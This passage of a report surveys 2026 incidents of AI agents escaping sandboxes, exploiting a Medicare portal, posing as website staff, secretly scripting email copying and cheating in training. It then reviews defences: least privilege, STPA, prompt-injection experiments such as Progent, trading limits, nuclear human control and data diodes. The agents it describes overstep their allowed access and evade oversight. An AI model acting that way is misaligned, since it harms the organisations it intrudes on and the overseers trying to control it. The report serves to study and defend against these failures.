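Those tests all asked the agents to hack something, which may be why some hacked the wrong thing. The Australian case is harder to explain this way. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was looking up how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. It was supposed to use published statistics, but when the normal way of getting them failed, it exploited a flaw in the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

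*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. It did not reach individual patient records, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. OpenAI said it discovered the activity in mid-August, but it did not tell Australia until September 10.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". He agreed that it might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent its email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five Australian government websites, and that the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents.

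In October, the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents a deliberately impossible task, which was to obtain the official answers to non-existent problems from a mathematics test owned by the research organisation Epoch AI. The researchers gave the agents internet access and made them persistent by repeatedly instructing them never to give up. About 40 agents probed Epoch's live website, and some posed as its staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents recognised the switch and found the real server again. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), which relays a report by BleepingComputer, says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch could not confirm this.

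### What ability added to access

| Incident | Access given on purpose | Access left open by mistake | Access the agent obtained or sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | The live database | None | None |
| Operator, 2025 | A way of paying | None | None |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | Public websites | None | Non-public files |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | A shared package service | None | The internet, Hugging Face's servers and an OpenAI cluster |
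| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Simulated targets | The internet | Systems of three organisations |
| AISI's tests, 2026 | The internet | None | False identities, and a volunteer's approval, which it did not get |

An agent needs less ability to do damage or enter systems when people leave more access open. The Replit and Operator cases required little ability beyond what the agents used in their normal work. Ability mattered much more at Hugging Face, because the agents had to find and combine unknown flaws. A weak program connected to the same package service would only have downloaded packages. Anthropic's cases are in between, since anyone with modest hacking skills could have entered those systems once internet access was open.

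None of these explanations requires the agents to be conscious. The investigators used the agents' tasks, rewards and written reasoning to trace what happened. That reasoning includes apparent excitement, such as "OH MY GOD!" when an agent found the message board, but a model trained on human writing can produce such words whether or not it feels anything.

None of the incidents came close to a catastrophe. The agents took or exposed limited data, and nobody has reported a death or injury. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update had no intelligence, but they did far more damage because much more depended on the machines they disabled. A similar break-in at a hospital or a water company could be far more serious, even if the agents were no more intelligent.

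### Negligence or failed alignment

Some experts blame poor security. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security of the sandboxes was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the Hugging Face hack an example of negligence rather than of a super-capable AI going rogue. Gulf News quotes both in *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026).

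Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found it had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know what this meant. OpenAI also had software that monitors agents' reasoning but had not connected it to these tests. The company estimates that the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. California, one of a dozen states suing OpenAI, alleges in a November 17 complaint that the company knowingly tested such models without proper oversight.

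Others see a failure of alignment, because the agents pursued something OpenAI did not want. OpenAI found that cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then rewarded it. Better security would not have removed that tendency. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

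Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping what it could do, according to Fortune (2026). His account is compatible with failed alignment, which doesn't require malice.

Both explanations can be true. A properly sealed sandbox would have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face, and agents that stopped at the limits of their task would not have attacked it even from a leaky sandbox. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A security engineer would conclude that OpenAI left out an effective precaution. An alignment researcher might answer that a model that behaves well in only one setting has not been reliably aligned.

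Anthropic considers its own three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had false information about where it was. That is fair for most of what Claude did, but less convincing for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and kept going.

Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that capability does not automatically bring power. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they take a position between the security experts and the safety community. They agree with the security experts that OpenAI took too few precautions and that known methods would have prevented the attack. But they don't think old security methods will be enough as agents improve, and they agree with the safety community that the problem is urgent. For additional funding, they would prioritize AI control, which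 limits what agents can do whatever their aims, over alignment. They also want companies to be liable for their agents' actions.

They concede that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, rather than after deployment, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The first concession matters for their account of power, which had tied AI's risks to deployment.

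They still see support for their view that AI develops gradually enough for people to react, because the agents' behaviour became public while they were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. This is partly right, since the developers' records preserved what the agents did, but people can react only to incidents that companies find and disclose, and the victims often noticed nothing. The organisations in Anthropic's review had not detected Claude, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI officials also knew for weeks about agents communicating through a public wiki and discussed it publicly only after Reuters had reported it.

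The underlying cause remains uncertain. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work, which could take months. Remedies may also have side effects. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspects the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

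### Forecasts of agents that acquire computing power

OpenAI could end the July attack by stopping the test runs, because the agents depended on its computers. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, describes how an agent might stop depending on its developer's computers. It could rent computing power from a cloud company and run there, then obtain money or hack more machines to spread further. The original developer could not switch it off. This is a forecast, and none of the agents in these incidents is known to have done it.

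Amodei made a more specific forecast in September 2026. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) quotes the passage. Amodei was arguing for slower development, and he did not say how likely this outcome was.

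The closest thing to evidence that an agent could set up a copy of its model elsewhere is the OpenAI cluster that the agents took over. Stuart Russell said in November that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its computing infrastructure. But the cluster supported the virtual machines in which agents' code ran, and controlling it is different from setting up a copy of the model elsewhere. An agent would need the model's weights and enough powerful chips to run a copy, and Mythos 5 could not even pay for a phone number.

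Thickstun's objection, that few computers can run the best models, applies more to Aguirre's forecast than to Amodei's. The hijacked machines in a botnet need only a small program that receives commands from a model running elsewhere. People who found where that model was running could still try to switch it off.

In November 2026, outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led some people to suspect that such an attack had begun. The US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible, though Mullin himself was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. The FAA outage was later linked to installing a router. JPMorgan reported a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a problem with network capacity.

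## Limiting what an AI system may reach and do

A company that deploys an AI agent usually buys the model from a developer and has little say in how the model behaves, but it can decide what the agent connects to and what it may do through each connection. The agents that broke into Hugging Face started with a single connection out of their sandbox, so even a short list of connections is worth checking carefully.

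Stix and colleagues recommend that deployers start with these outside factors because researchers don't yet agree on how to measure the inside ones. Researchers dispute which abilities a system needs to cause a loss of control, and even whether copying itself is one of them. AI companies also define their warning levels differently. In 2025 Anthropic's threshold for AI research was a model that could do all the work of one of its entry-level remote researchers, while Google DeepMind's was a model that had substantially sped up AI progress. Neither threshold would help a water company decide whether to connect an agent to its pumps, but the company can list every pump and password the agent could use.

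### Reviewing an agent before it starts work

The deployer first assesses criticality by describing the job and the setting, then asking whether a malfunction could do severe harm and whether it could spread before anyone had time to respond. Stix and colleagues suggest treating critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself as high-stakes settings. The deployer also traces how a failure could pass to other systems, including those without AI. Some proposals should be rejected at this stage. The report would not allow an AI system direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

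The next step is to remove access that the task doesn't need. The report's example is an assistant that summarises and answers someone's email. The proposed design includes internet access, but the assistant doesn't need it to write replies because the user can supply any missing facts. It doesn't need all the user's files either, because the user can put the ones it may attach in a single folder. If it can see only free and busy times on the calendar, it can arrange meetings without seeing that the user has a medical appointment.

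Third, the deployer applies least privilege, the security rule that a system gets only the permissions its task requires. The email assistant would have had permission to delete messages, but it can archive them instead. Archiving tidies the inbox just as well, and the user can get the messages back if the assistant makes a mistake.

The deployer then weighs the effects of each reduction in human review. If the user has to approve every email, they may catch a confidential attachment, but they also lose much of the time the assistant was meant to save. The deployer could compromise by requiring approval only for messages with attachments. Permission to run any code is harder to limit in this way, because the assistant can then take actions that nobody sees.

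Finally, the deployer repeats the review at set intervals and whenever the risk changes, for example when a more capable model replaces the old one or the inbox starts to receive more sensitive mail. Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to think about such changes. They define a "capability-control gap" as the difference between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to monitor and stop them:

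G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The gap between an AI system's capabilities and its safeguards can't be calculated, because there are no agreed units for either. The gap can widen without danger if the safeguards had enough margin, and a gap that hasn't changed may already be unsafe. A better model is therefore a reason to check the old limits, but it doesn't prove that they have failed.

### Harm when every part works

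Cascading failures can be hard for a deployer to find. Engineers in aviation and other high-risk industries use a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), the method works from losses to hazards, then to unsafe control actions, and finally to safety constraints. At a water company, the loss might be homes without water, and the hazard might be low pressure in the pipes. An unsafe control action would be slowing a pump while demand is rising, and the constraint would forbid this when pressure is already low.

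STPA also counts a missing action as unsafe, along with actions that come at the wrong time or last too long. Many security rules are lists of forbidden commands, so they don't cover an agent that leaves people without water by failing to speed up a pump before the morning peak.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the method to AI. They treat safety as keeping a whole system within its constraints, and stress that each AI may work exactly as its developers trained it to and still contribute to harm. Suppose one agent lets a district's water tank run low in the afternoon because electricity is expensive, while another schedules a pump repair for the same evening. Both have followed their instructions, but the district now has an almost empty tank and no pump to refill it. Their analysis covers a simple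 control loop and leaves systems with several agents, where such conflicts seem most likely, for later work.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, turn the results of such an analysis into rules for an agent's tools. In their example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease to a calendar. It clashes with a meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, accidentally telling them about the appointment. Nobody attacked the agent, and both the calendar and the email tool worked properly. The proposed rules have four tiers:

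- Block: private details may not go into an email to someone who isn't entitled to see them.
- Require: after each change to an event, the agent must email everyone attending.
- Allow: the first such email to each person needs no approval.
- Confirm: the user decides in ambiguous or high-stakes cases, such as whether an email should include private information.

The second tier deals with omissions, which a list of prohibitions would miss. A separate program would check every tool call before it ran, so the agent could not skip a rule. Doshi's team built a formal model of this arrangement and had software search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The software quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The guarantee depends on correct labels, since an appointment wrongly marked as public would still get through. The team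 had also not yet built the checks into a working agent.

A company might ask a language model to do the safety analysis, but that adds another system that can fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to such a tool and found hazards that included emailing a report with unresolved errors and letting a tampered description steer the analysis.

### An illustrative example: pumps at a water utility

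Suppose a water utility wants an agent to adjust its pumps to save electricity. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, advise operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. They also write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. The utility therefore leaves its alarms and emergency shutdowns as they are, and lets the agent work only within limits that engineers have set.

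| | The agent's access and permissions |
|---|---|
| May read | Tank levels, pressure, flow and electricity prices |
| May propose, for an operator to approve | The next day's pumping schedule, and switching a pump on or off |
| May change alone | The speed setting of one pump, by at most 2 percentage points an hour |
| Has no access to | Chemical dosing, alarms, staff passwords, the internet, and the device that enforces the speed limit |

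Engineers choose a normal speed for the pump, and an alarm sounds if the setting moves 10 percentage points away from it. An operator checks the setting every 4 hours and returns it to normal if it has drifted for no good reason. The worst case is an agent that makes the largest permitted change in the same direction every hour:

largest drift = largest change per hour × hours between checks

The largest drift is 2 × 4 = 8 points with a check every 4 hours, which is under the alarm limit, but 12 points with a check every 6 hours, which is over it. The next table shows the largest drift, in percentage points, for other combinations.

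| Largest change per hour | Check every 2 hours | Every 4 hours | Every 6 hours | Every 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 points | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 3 points | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |

The utility has to set the permission and the review time together. If a manager moves from 4-hour to 6-hour checks to save staff time, the possible drift increases by half, even though the agent's software hasn't changed. If the manager also cuts the permission to 1 point an hour, the possible drift stays at 6 points, and checking every 8 hours would still be enough.

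The 8-point figure assumes that the operator checks on time and corrects the setting at once. If the correction takes another hour, the drift reaches 10 points and sets off the alarm. If the operator misses a check, the alarm sounds an hour after the check was due, and the utility depends on someone hearing it. The utility could instead forbid any setting more than 8 points from normal. The drift could then not exceed 8 points even if the operator missed a check, but an operator would have to intervene if the pump needed to run faster than the limit allowed during a heatwave.

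The operator could also defeat the limit by accident. If they accept an 8-point drift as the new normal, the agent can add another 8 points before the next check, for a total of 16. The alarm should therefore measure drift from a value that only the engineers can change. If the utility lets the agent adjust five pumps, each could drift by 8 points without setting off an alarm, but together they could cut the pressure too far. For this reason, the pipes need a pressure alarm as well.

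A check also does little good if the operator reads only the agent's own summary. A stuck sensor could show a nearly empty tank as full, misleading both the agent and the operator. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to compare AI output with other evidence, such as separate sensors or what they can see and hear. They also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the skill to run equipment by hand, which they would need if the agent failed. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* reports that the guidance ends by emphasising human decisions, failsafes and systems that detect unusual behaviour.

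### Experiments on tool permissions

Most experiments on agents' permissions concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise recent emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tests a program that checks each tool call against a list of rules and blocks any call the rules don't allow. The rules can limit how an agent uses a tool as well as which tools it can use, so they might let it message the user but no one else.

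A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have altered. It can propose new rules as the agent learns more. Another program then checks mathematically whether the new rules would permit any action that the old ones did not. Somebody has to approve them if they would; otherwise they take effect automatically. An attacker who fools the language model therefore can't widen the agent's permissions without that approval.

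Progent greatly reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on two standard tests, AgentDojo and ASB. Except where noted in the table, the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the team assumed a careless user who approves every request for wider permissions.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, with the first rules fixed | 39.9% | 2.5% |
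| AgentDojo, with a person reviewing the first rules and every expansion | 39.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, with the agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |

Shi and colleagues report that, when nobody was attacking, agents with Progent completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without it, or marginally fewer with some models. A cruder defence, which removed whole tools before the agent started, prevented more ordinary tasks and stopped fewer attacks than Progent. It could remove or keep the email tool, for example, but could not limit email to one person.

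These results are good evidence that narrower permissions can prevent harm, because the same agents faced the same attacks with and without the rules. They also suggest that permissions still help when a model is harder to fool, as Claude Sonnet 4 was. However, all the attacks came from outsiders. Progent would also check a harmful call that the agent came up with on its own, but the experiments don't show how well its rules would stop an agent that kept looking for ways around them.

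Progent also can't stop harm that the permissions allow. An agent with permission to buy any kettle could fall for a fake review and buy the attacker's kettle. The pump agent could obey its limit of 2 points an hour and still move the setting the wrong way every time. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent doesn't cover attacks that work through what the agent writes, and that its guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which people easily get wrong when they write them by hand.

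Newer experiments suggest that giving agents wide permissions and trusting them to use no more than they need works badly. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave eleven models a choice between tools with different levels of privilege. Most of them sometimes chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one was enough. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so less than 10% of the time, but still did it in some settings. Agents became much more likely to switch to powerful tools after a weaker one had failed. Similarly, the OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal after the normal way of getting its data had failed.

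Models do worse when someone is trying to trick them. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) let four models manage their own privileges and ran 500 carefully designed attacks on each model in each of two set-ups. On average, 90.55% of attacks succeeded against agents that decided one step at a time, and 79.05% against agents that planned first. These rates aren't comparable with Progent's, since the attacks were different, but they are a strong reason to enforce limits outside the model. The more capable models tended to be more vulnerable because they were better at following complicated instructions, including the attacker's, which suggests that a deployer shouldn't relax permissions just because a new model is more capable.

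### Objections to limiting access

Critics can argue that an agent is useful because it can do many things, including some nobody thought of in advance. Stix and colleagues accept that their limits reduce what a system can do. The experiments with Progent suggest that this loss can be small when the task is clear. The loss is probably larger for a general assistant, whose tasks are hard to list. Doshi and colleagues therefore recommend agents built for a particular task. The water utility could use one agent for pumps and another for customers' letters, so that a hidden instruction in a letter could not affect the pumps.

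People may also approve requests without reading them. Doshi's team cite research showing that frequent notifications make users stop paying attention, and they would ask the user only when a decision could lead to a real loss. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of changes to the rules required approval. Attacks rarely succeeded even when the user approved everything, partly because the language model that wrote the rules often didn't propose the permissions an attacker wanted. The utility has further protection because no operator can approve a pump speed that the limiting device doesn't allow. Stix and colleagues suggest considering whether the email assistant should be able to ask for more permissions at all. If it couldn't, the user would have to notice when it needed them.

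Cost is a harder objection to answer, because a company that pays for these controls may lose business to one that doesn't. Bengio and colleagues report that most efforts to manage AI risk are still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices. Some limits cost almost nothing, such as not giving the pump agent staff passwords, and a company has its own reasons to avoid a deleted database. But a company pays for human review every day, while much of the benefit may go to outsiders. Good advice is unlikely to be enough to make companies pay for review, so it would help to put the same legal duty on every competitor. Competition is a weaker excuse for a water utility, because its customers usually can't switch to another supplier.

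The most serious objection is that a capable system might obtain access its deployer didn't give it. Limits can still make this harder. Each connection the deployer removes leaves the system one fewer way to get that access, and an agent that can act only through a network couldn't directly change a speed limiter that has no network connection. The agent might still persuade an engineer to change the limiter, so the utility could require a second engineer to agree.

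None of this guarantees safety against a system much more capable than today's. Stix and colleagues concede that future systems might get around these limits in ways nobody can foresee, and Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their method would work for AGI or superintelligence. The decision about criticality then matters more than any rule about permissions. Before connecting an agent, the utility should assume that every software limit has failed and ask what the agent could do. The utility can probably accept the risk if the agent could only waste electricity, but if it could poison the water, the utility should keep it off the dosing equipment and any network that leads there.

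## Controls at exchanges, utilities, laboratories, data centres and weapons

A water utility can restrict its own pump agent but not agents that other people deploy, and some of those people will set no limits. However, whoever controls a resource can still refuse requests to use it. For example, a stock exchange can reject every order priced more than 5% away from the recent price, whether it comes from a person, a crude program or a very capable AI.

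A control such as a price limit works even when nobody knows what an AI system can do. This is more useful now that models, as Bengio and colleagues report, more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Developers may therefore miss dangerous abilities before they release a model. But a missed ability may defeat an identity check, since an agent that can invent people, as one did in AISI's tests, might also open accounts in their names.

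### Trading

The main American control on automated orders is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. It applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders straight to an exchange. They must block an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is out of range, or if it looks like a duplicate. Each firm must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

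A capital limit works properly only if the broker also counts orders it has sent that nobody has filled yet:

accept a new order only if holdings + waiting orders + new order ≤ limit

Suppose the position limit is $2 million, and a trader holds $1.5 million of shares and has $0.4 million of orders waiting. A new order for $0.2 million would bring the total to $2.1 million, so the broker rejects it. A broker that ignored the waiting orders would count only $1.7 million and accept it. The SEC found that Knight Capital's position limits left out waiting orders. Knight also had no firm-wide capital limit that could automatically block an order.

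The rule was already in force when Knight lost more than $460 million in August 2012. Brokers had been required to comply with it since July 2011, except for some requirements that the SEC postponed to that November. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls before the deadline and concluded that they satisfied the rule. But the staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the system that sent orders malfunctioned.

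Several of Knight's controls could not prevent its loss. Senior staff watched the unwanted positions grow on a monitoring screen from the start of trading, but the screen could not block orders, raised no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Another control kept prices within 9.5% of the best available quote, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 that caused the loss. The SEC thought that a written procedure requiring someone to double-check the installation could have prevented the loss.

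Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. The firm fixed that desk's system without considering whether its other systems could send out bad orders too.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant. The fine was under 3% of what the firm had already lost, so it can't have added much to Knight's reasons for being careful. A rule and a strong financial interest were already in place and had not prevented the loss. An inspector who tried to send a harmless but oversized test order through the system in 2011 might have done more good than the later fine.

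A later mistake gives better evidence that automatic blocks work. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The UK regulators that fined the bank in 2024 found that its controls had blocked $255 billion of this, more than half. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had dismissed a pop-up warning without having to read all of it. The bank was under British rules, but the lesson applies to the American one too: a hard block can stop an order when a warning that a person can dismiss does not.

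Exchanges also limit how far prices can move. For most large American companies, a share can't trade more than 5% above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Separate rules halt the whole market if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The 7% halt occurred four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time. But on August 24, 2015, exchanges paused individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder for traders to work out what some of the funds were worth.

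Price limits would have caught only part of Knight's error. In 75 of the 154 stocks involved, Knight accounted for more than 20% of trading and contributed to price moves of over 5%, and 37 of those stocks moved by more than 10%. Even a large move may not trigger a pause if it is spread over most of 45 minutes. A functioning capital limit would have stopped the orders in every stock, because it depends on how much the firm has bought, not on how far the price has moved.

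Brokers apply capital limits to each customer separately, so a trader with accounts at 20 brokers, each with a $2 million limit, can reach $40 million in total. If the accounts are in 20 different names, the brokers may never connect them. A price limit still applies to all the orders together.

### Nuclear weapons

On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The following month, the annual US defence act made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress can change that policy, and it doesn't bind other countries.

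The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (December 1, 2025) demands human control and oversight of the whole system for commanding nuclear weapons and communicating with the forces that hold them, not just of the launch decision. The resolution doesn't bind states. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Six of the nine votes against came from nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea.

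These votes don't mean that the six want machines to launch missiles. The resolution notes that Britain and France have a long-standing policy of human control. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US delegation's explanation for voting against a companion resolution on military AI in general, which the delegation said risked leading to a global regime with centralised control over the technology. This evidence suggests that governments disagree less about who should decide to launch than about whether anyone else may hold them to a commitment to human control.

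Diplomacy in 2026 hasn't closed the gap. At talks in Geneva in June, many participants said humans must make decisions about using nuclear weapons, according to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. India took the same position at the UN in October, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). In December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, but all nine boycotted the conference, WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports.

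No binding rule covers less destructive weapons either. Around 100 countries wanted to regulate weapons that work with little or no human oversight, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed regulation. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that the talks ended in November with an agreement to discuss possible rules for up to two more years.

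The UN General Assembly resolution urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies and to tell "relevant forums" about them voluntarily, without prejudice to national security. It sets up no inspections, so each state checks only itself. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

Inspections would be difficult even if states agreed to them. Satellite photographs can reveal a missile silo but not the software in a command centre. If a state showed inspectors its code, they couldn't easily tell whether the real system ran the same code, or whether someone had replaced it after they left. The state would also be reluctant to show its code, since this might help an enemy attack the system. Hardware is somewhat easier to inspect, because an inspector could in principle check that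 a launch circuit stays open until two people turn switches several metres apart, as the crews of American land-based missiles must.

A state could also keep its promise and still leave most of the decision to a machine. If an AI system reports an attack, recommends a response and leaves a president two minutes to approve it, a human has made the decision, but mostly on the basis of the AI's output. The Soviet Perimeter system would have satisfied the promise, because a crew in a bunker carried out its last step. The General Assembly's resolution refers to this problem, mentioning shorter response times and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The 2024 promise covers only the decision, so it would not have prevented the false alarm of 1983.

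### Power and water

The December 2025 guidance by CISA and ASD's ACSC, co-written with seven other agencies, covers AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. One of its most useful recommendations is to prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to an AI system for analysis without giving that system permanent access to the plant. An AI system that predicts when a generator will fail needs temperature and vibration readings, but not the ability to switch the generator off.

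A utility can enforce this with a data diode, a device with a light source on the plant's side and a light sensor on the other. Readings can pass out as flashes of light, but nothing can come back, because the outer side has no light source and the inner side has no sensor. Even an attacker who took over every computer outside the plant would have no signal path through the device. The drawback is that the AI can only advise. It could not make even the small pump speed changes allowed in the earlier example, so an operator would have to enter them by hand.

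The agencies advise limiting how much AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, but they don't forbid AI control. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also want utilities to decide in advance how badly an AI system may perform before the plant switches back to ordinary automation, and to plan how staff would bypass the AI system.

Human approval is a weaker safeguard if the AI raises too many alarms. The guidance tells operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real ones, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a company has 100 generators, one of which will fail this month. The AI detects 90% of coming failures but also raises a false alarm for 5% of healthy generators:

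- expected real alarms: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9
- expected false alarms: 99 × 0.05 = 4.95

Only about 15% of the alarms are real, so an engineer who has found nothing wrong with five generators may not check the sixth carefully.

All of this advice is voluntary, as the document's disclaimer states. It imposes no duty to report, so regulators can't use it to learn how many utilities follow the advice. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), from the water industry's centre for sharing security information, passed it on to utilities the next day and noted that attackers increasingly target control systems. Some utilities may also have AI they never chose, because manufacturers now build it into equipment, which sometimes needs an internet connection. The agencies advise buyers to ask whether a product works without a constant connection and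 whether they can turn the AI off.

Physical separation has failed before. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It reached computers that had no internet connection, probably on USB drives that people carried in. A plant with a data diode therefore still has to control what its staff and contractors plug in.

In the European Union, some of these precautions will become law. The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the running of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its maker must manage the risks, make the system keep logs and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. A utility that uses it must monitor how it performs, keep the logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. A company that breaks these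 duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved them to December 2, 2027. Many systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their makers change the design significantly. It is unclear whether the pump agent would count as a safety component. A utility that wanted to avoid the duties could argue that the agent's job is to save electricity, but the Act's general definition includes parts whose failure endangers people.

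### Computing power and biology

An AI agent that stopped depending on its developer's computers would have to run elsewhere, most easily on servers rented from a cloud company. Cloud companies could require proof of identity from anyone who rents a large amount of computing power, as banks do before opening an account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trains a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal had not become a final rule by mid-2025. Providers do check customers, mainly to make sure they get paid, but they learn little from a valid card about who is using the servers.

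There is little evidence on whether such checks would stop an AI agent. In the best example, Mythos 5 couldn't get a phone number for an email account, so it used a provider that didn't require one. A voluntary check on cloud customers would have the same weakness, since an agent might need only one careless provider with enough chips.

People can also lend an agent their identity. Banks have had to identify their customers for decades, and criminals still use stolen documents, shell companies and people who open accounts for a fee. An agent with money could likewise pay someone to open an account with genuine documents.

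Companies that make DNA to order for researchers can apply similar controls. A dangerous order could come from a person with AI help or from an AI agent acting alone. In either case, the company can check whether the customer is a legitimate laboratory and whether the order matches anything on a list of sequences of concern. Many large suppliers already do both voluntarily. In 2024 the White House issued a policy that would require federally funded scientists to buy DNA from companies that screen orders, but an executive order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace it. Britain's 2024 screening guidance is voluntary.

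A DNA supplier's check complements the safeguards in AI models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A customer can avoid those safeguards by using a model without them, but the supplier's check applies whichever model the customer used, if any.

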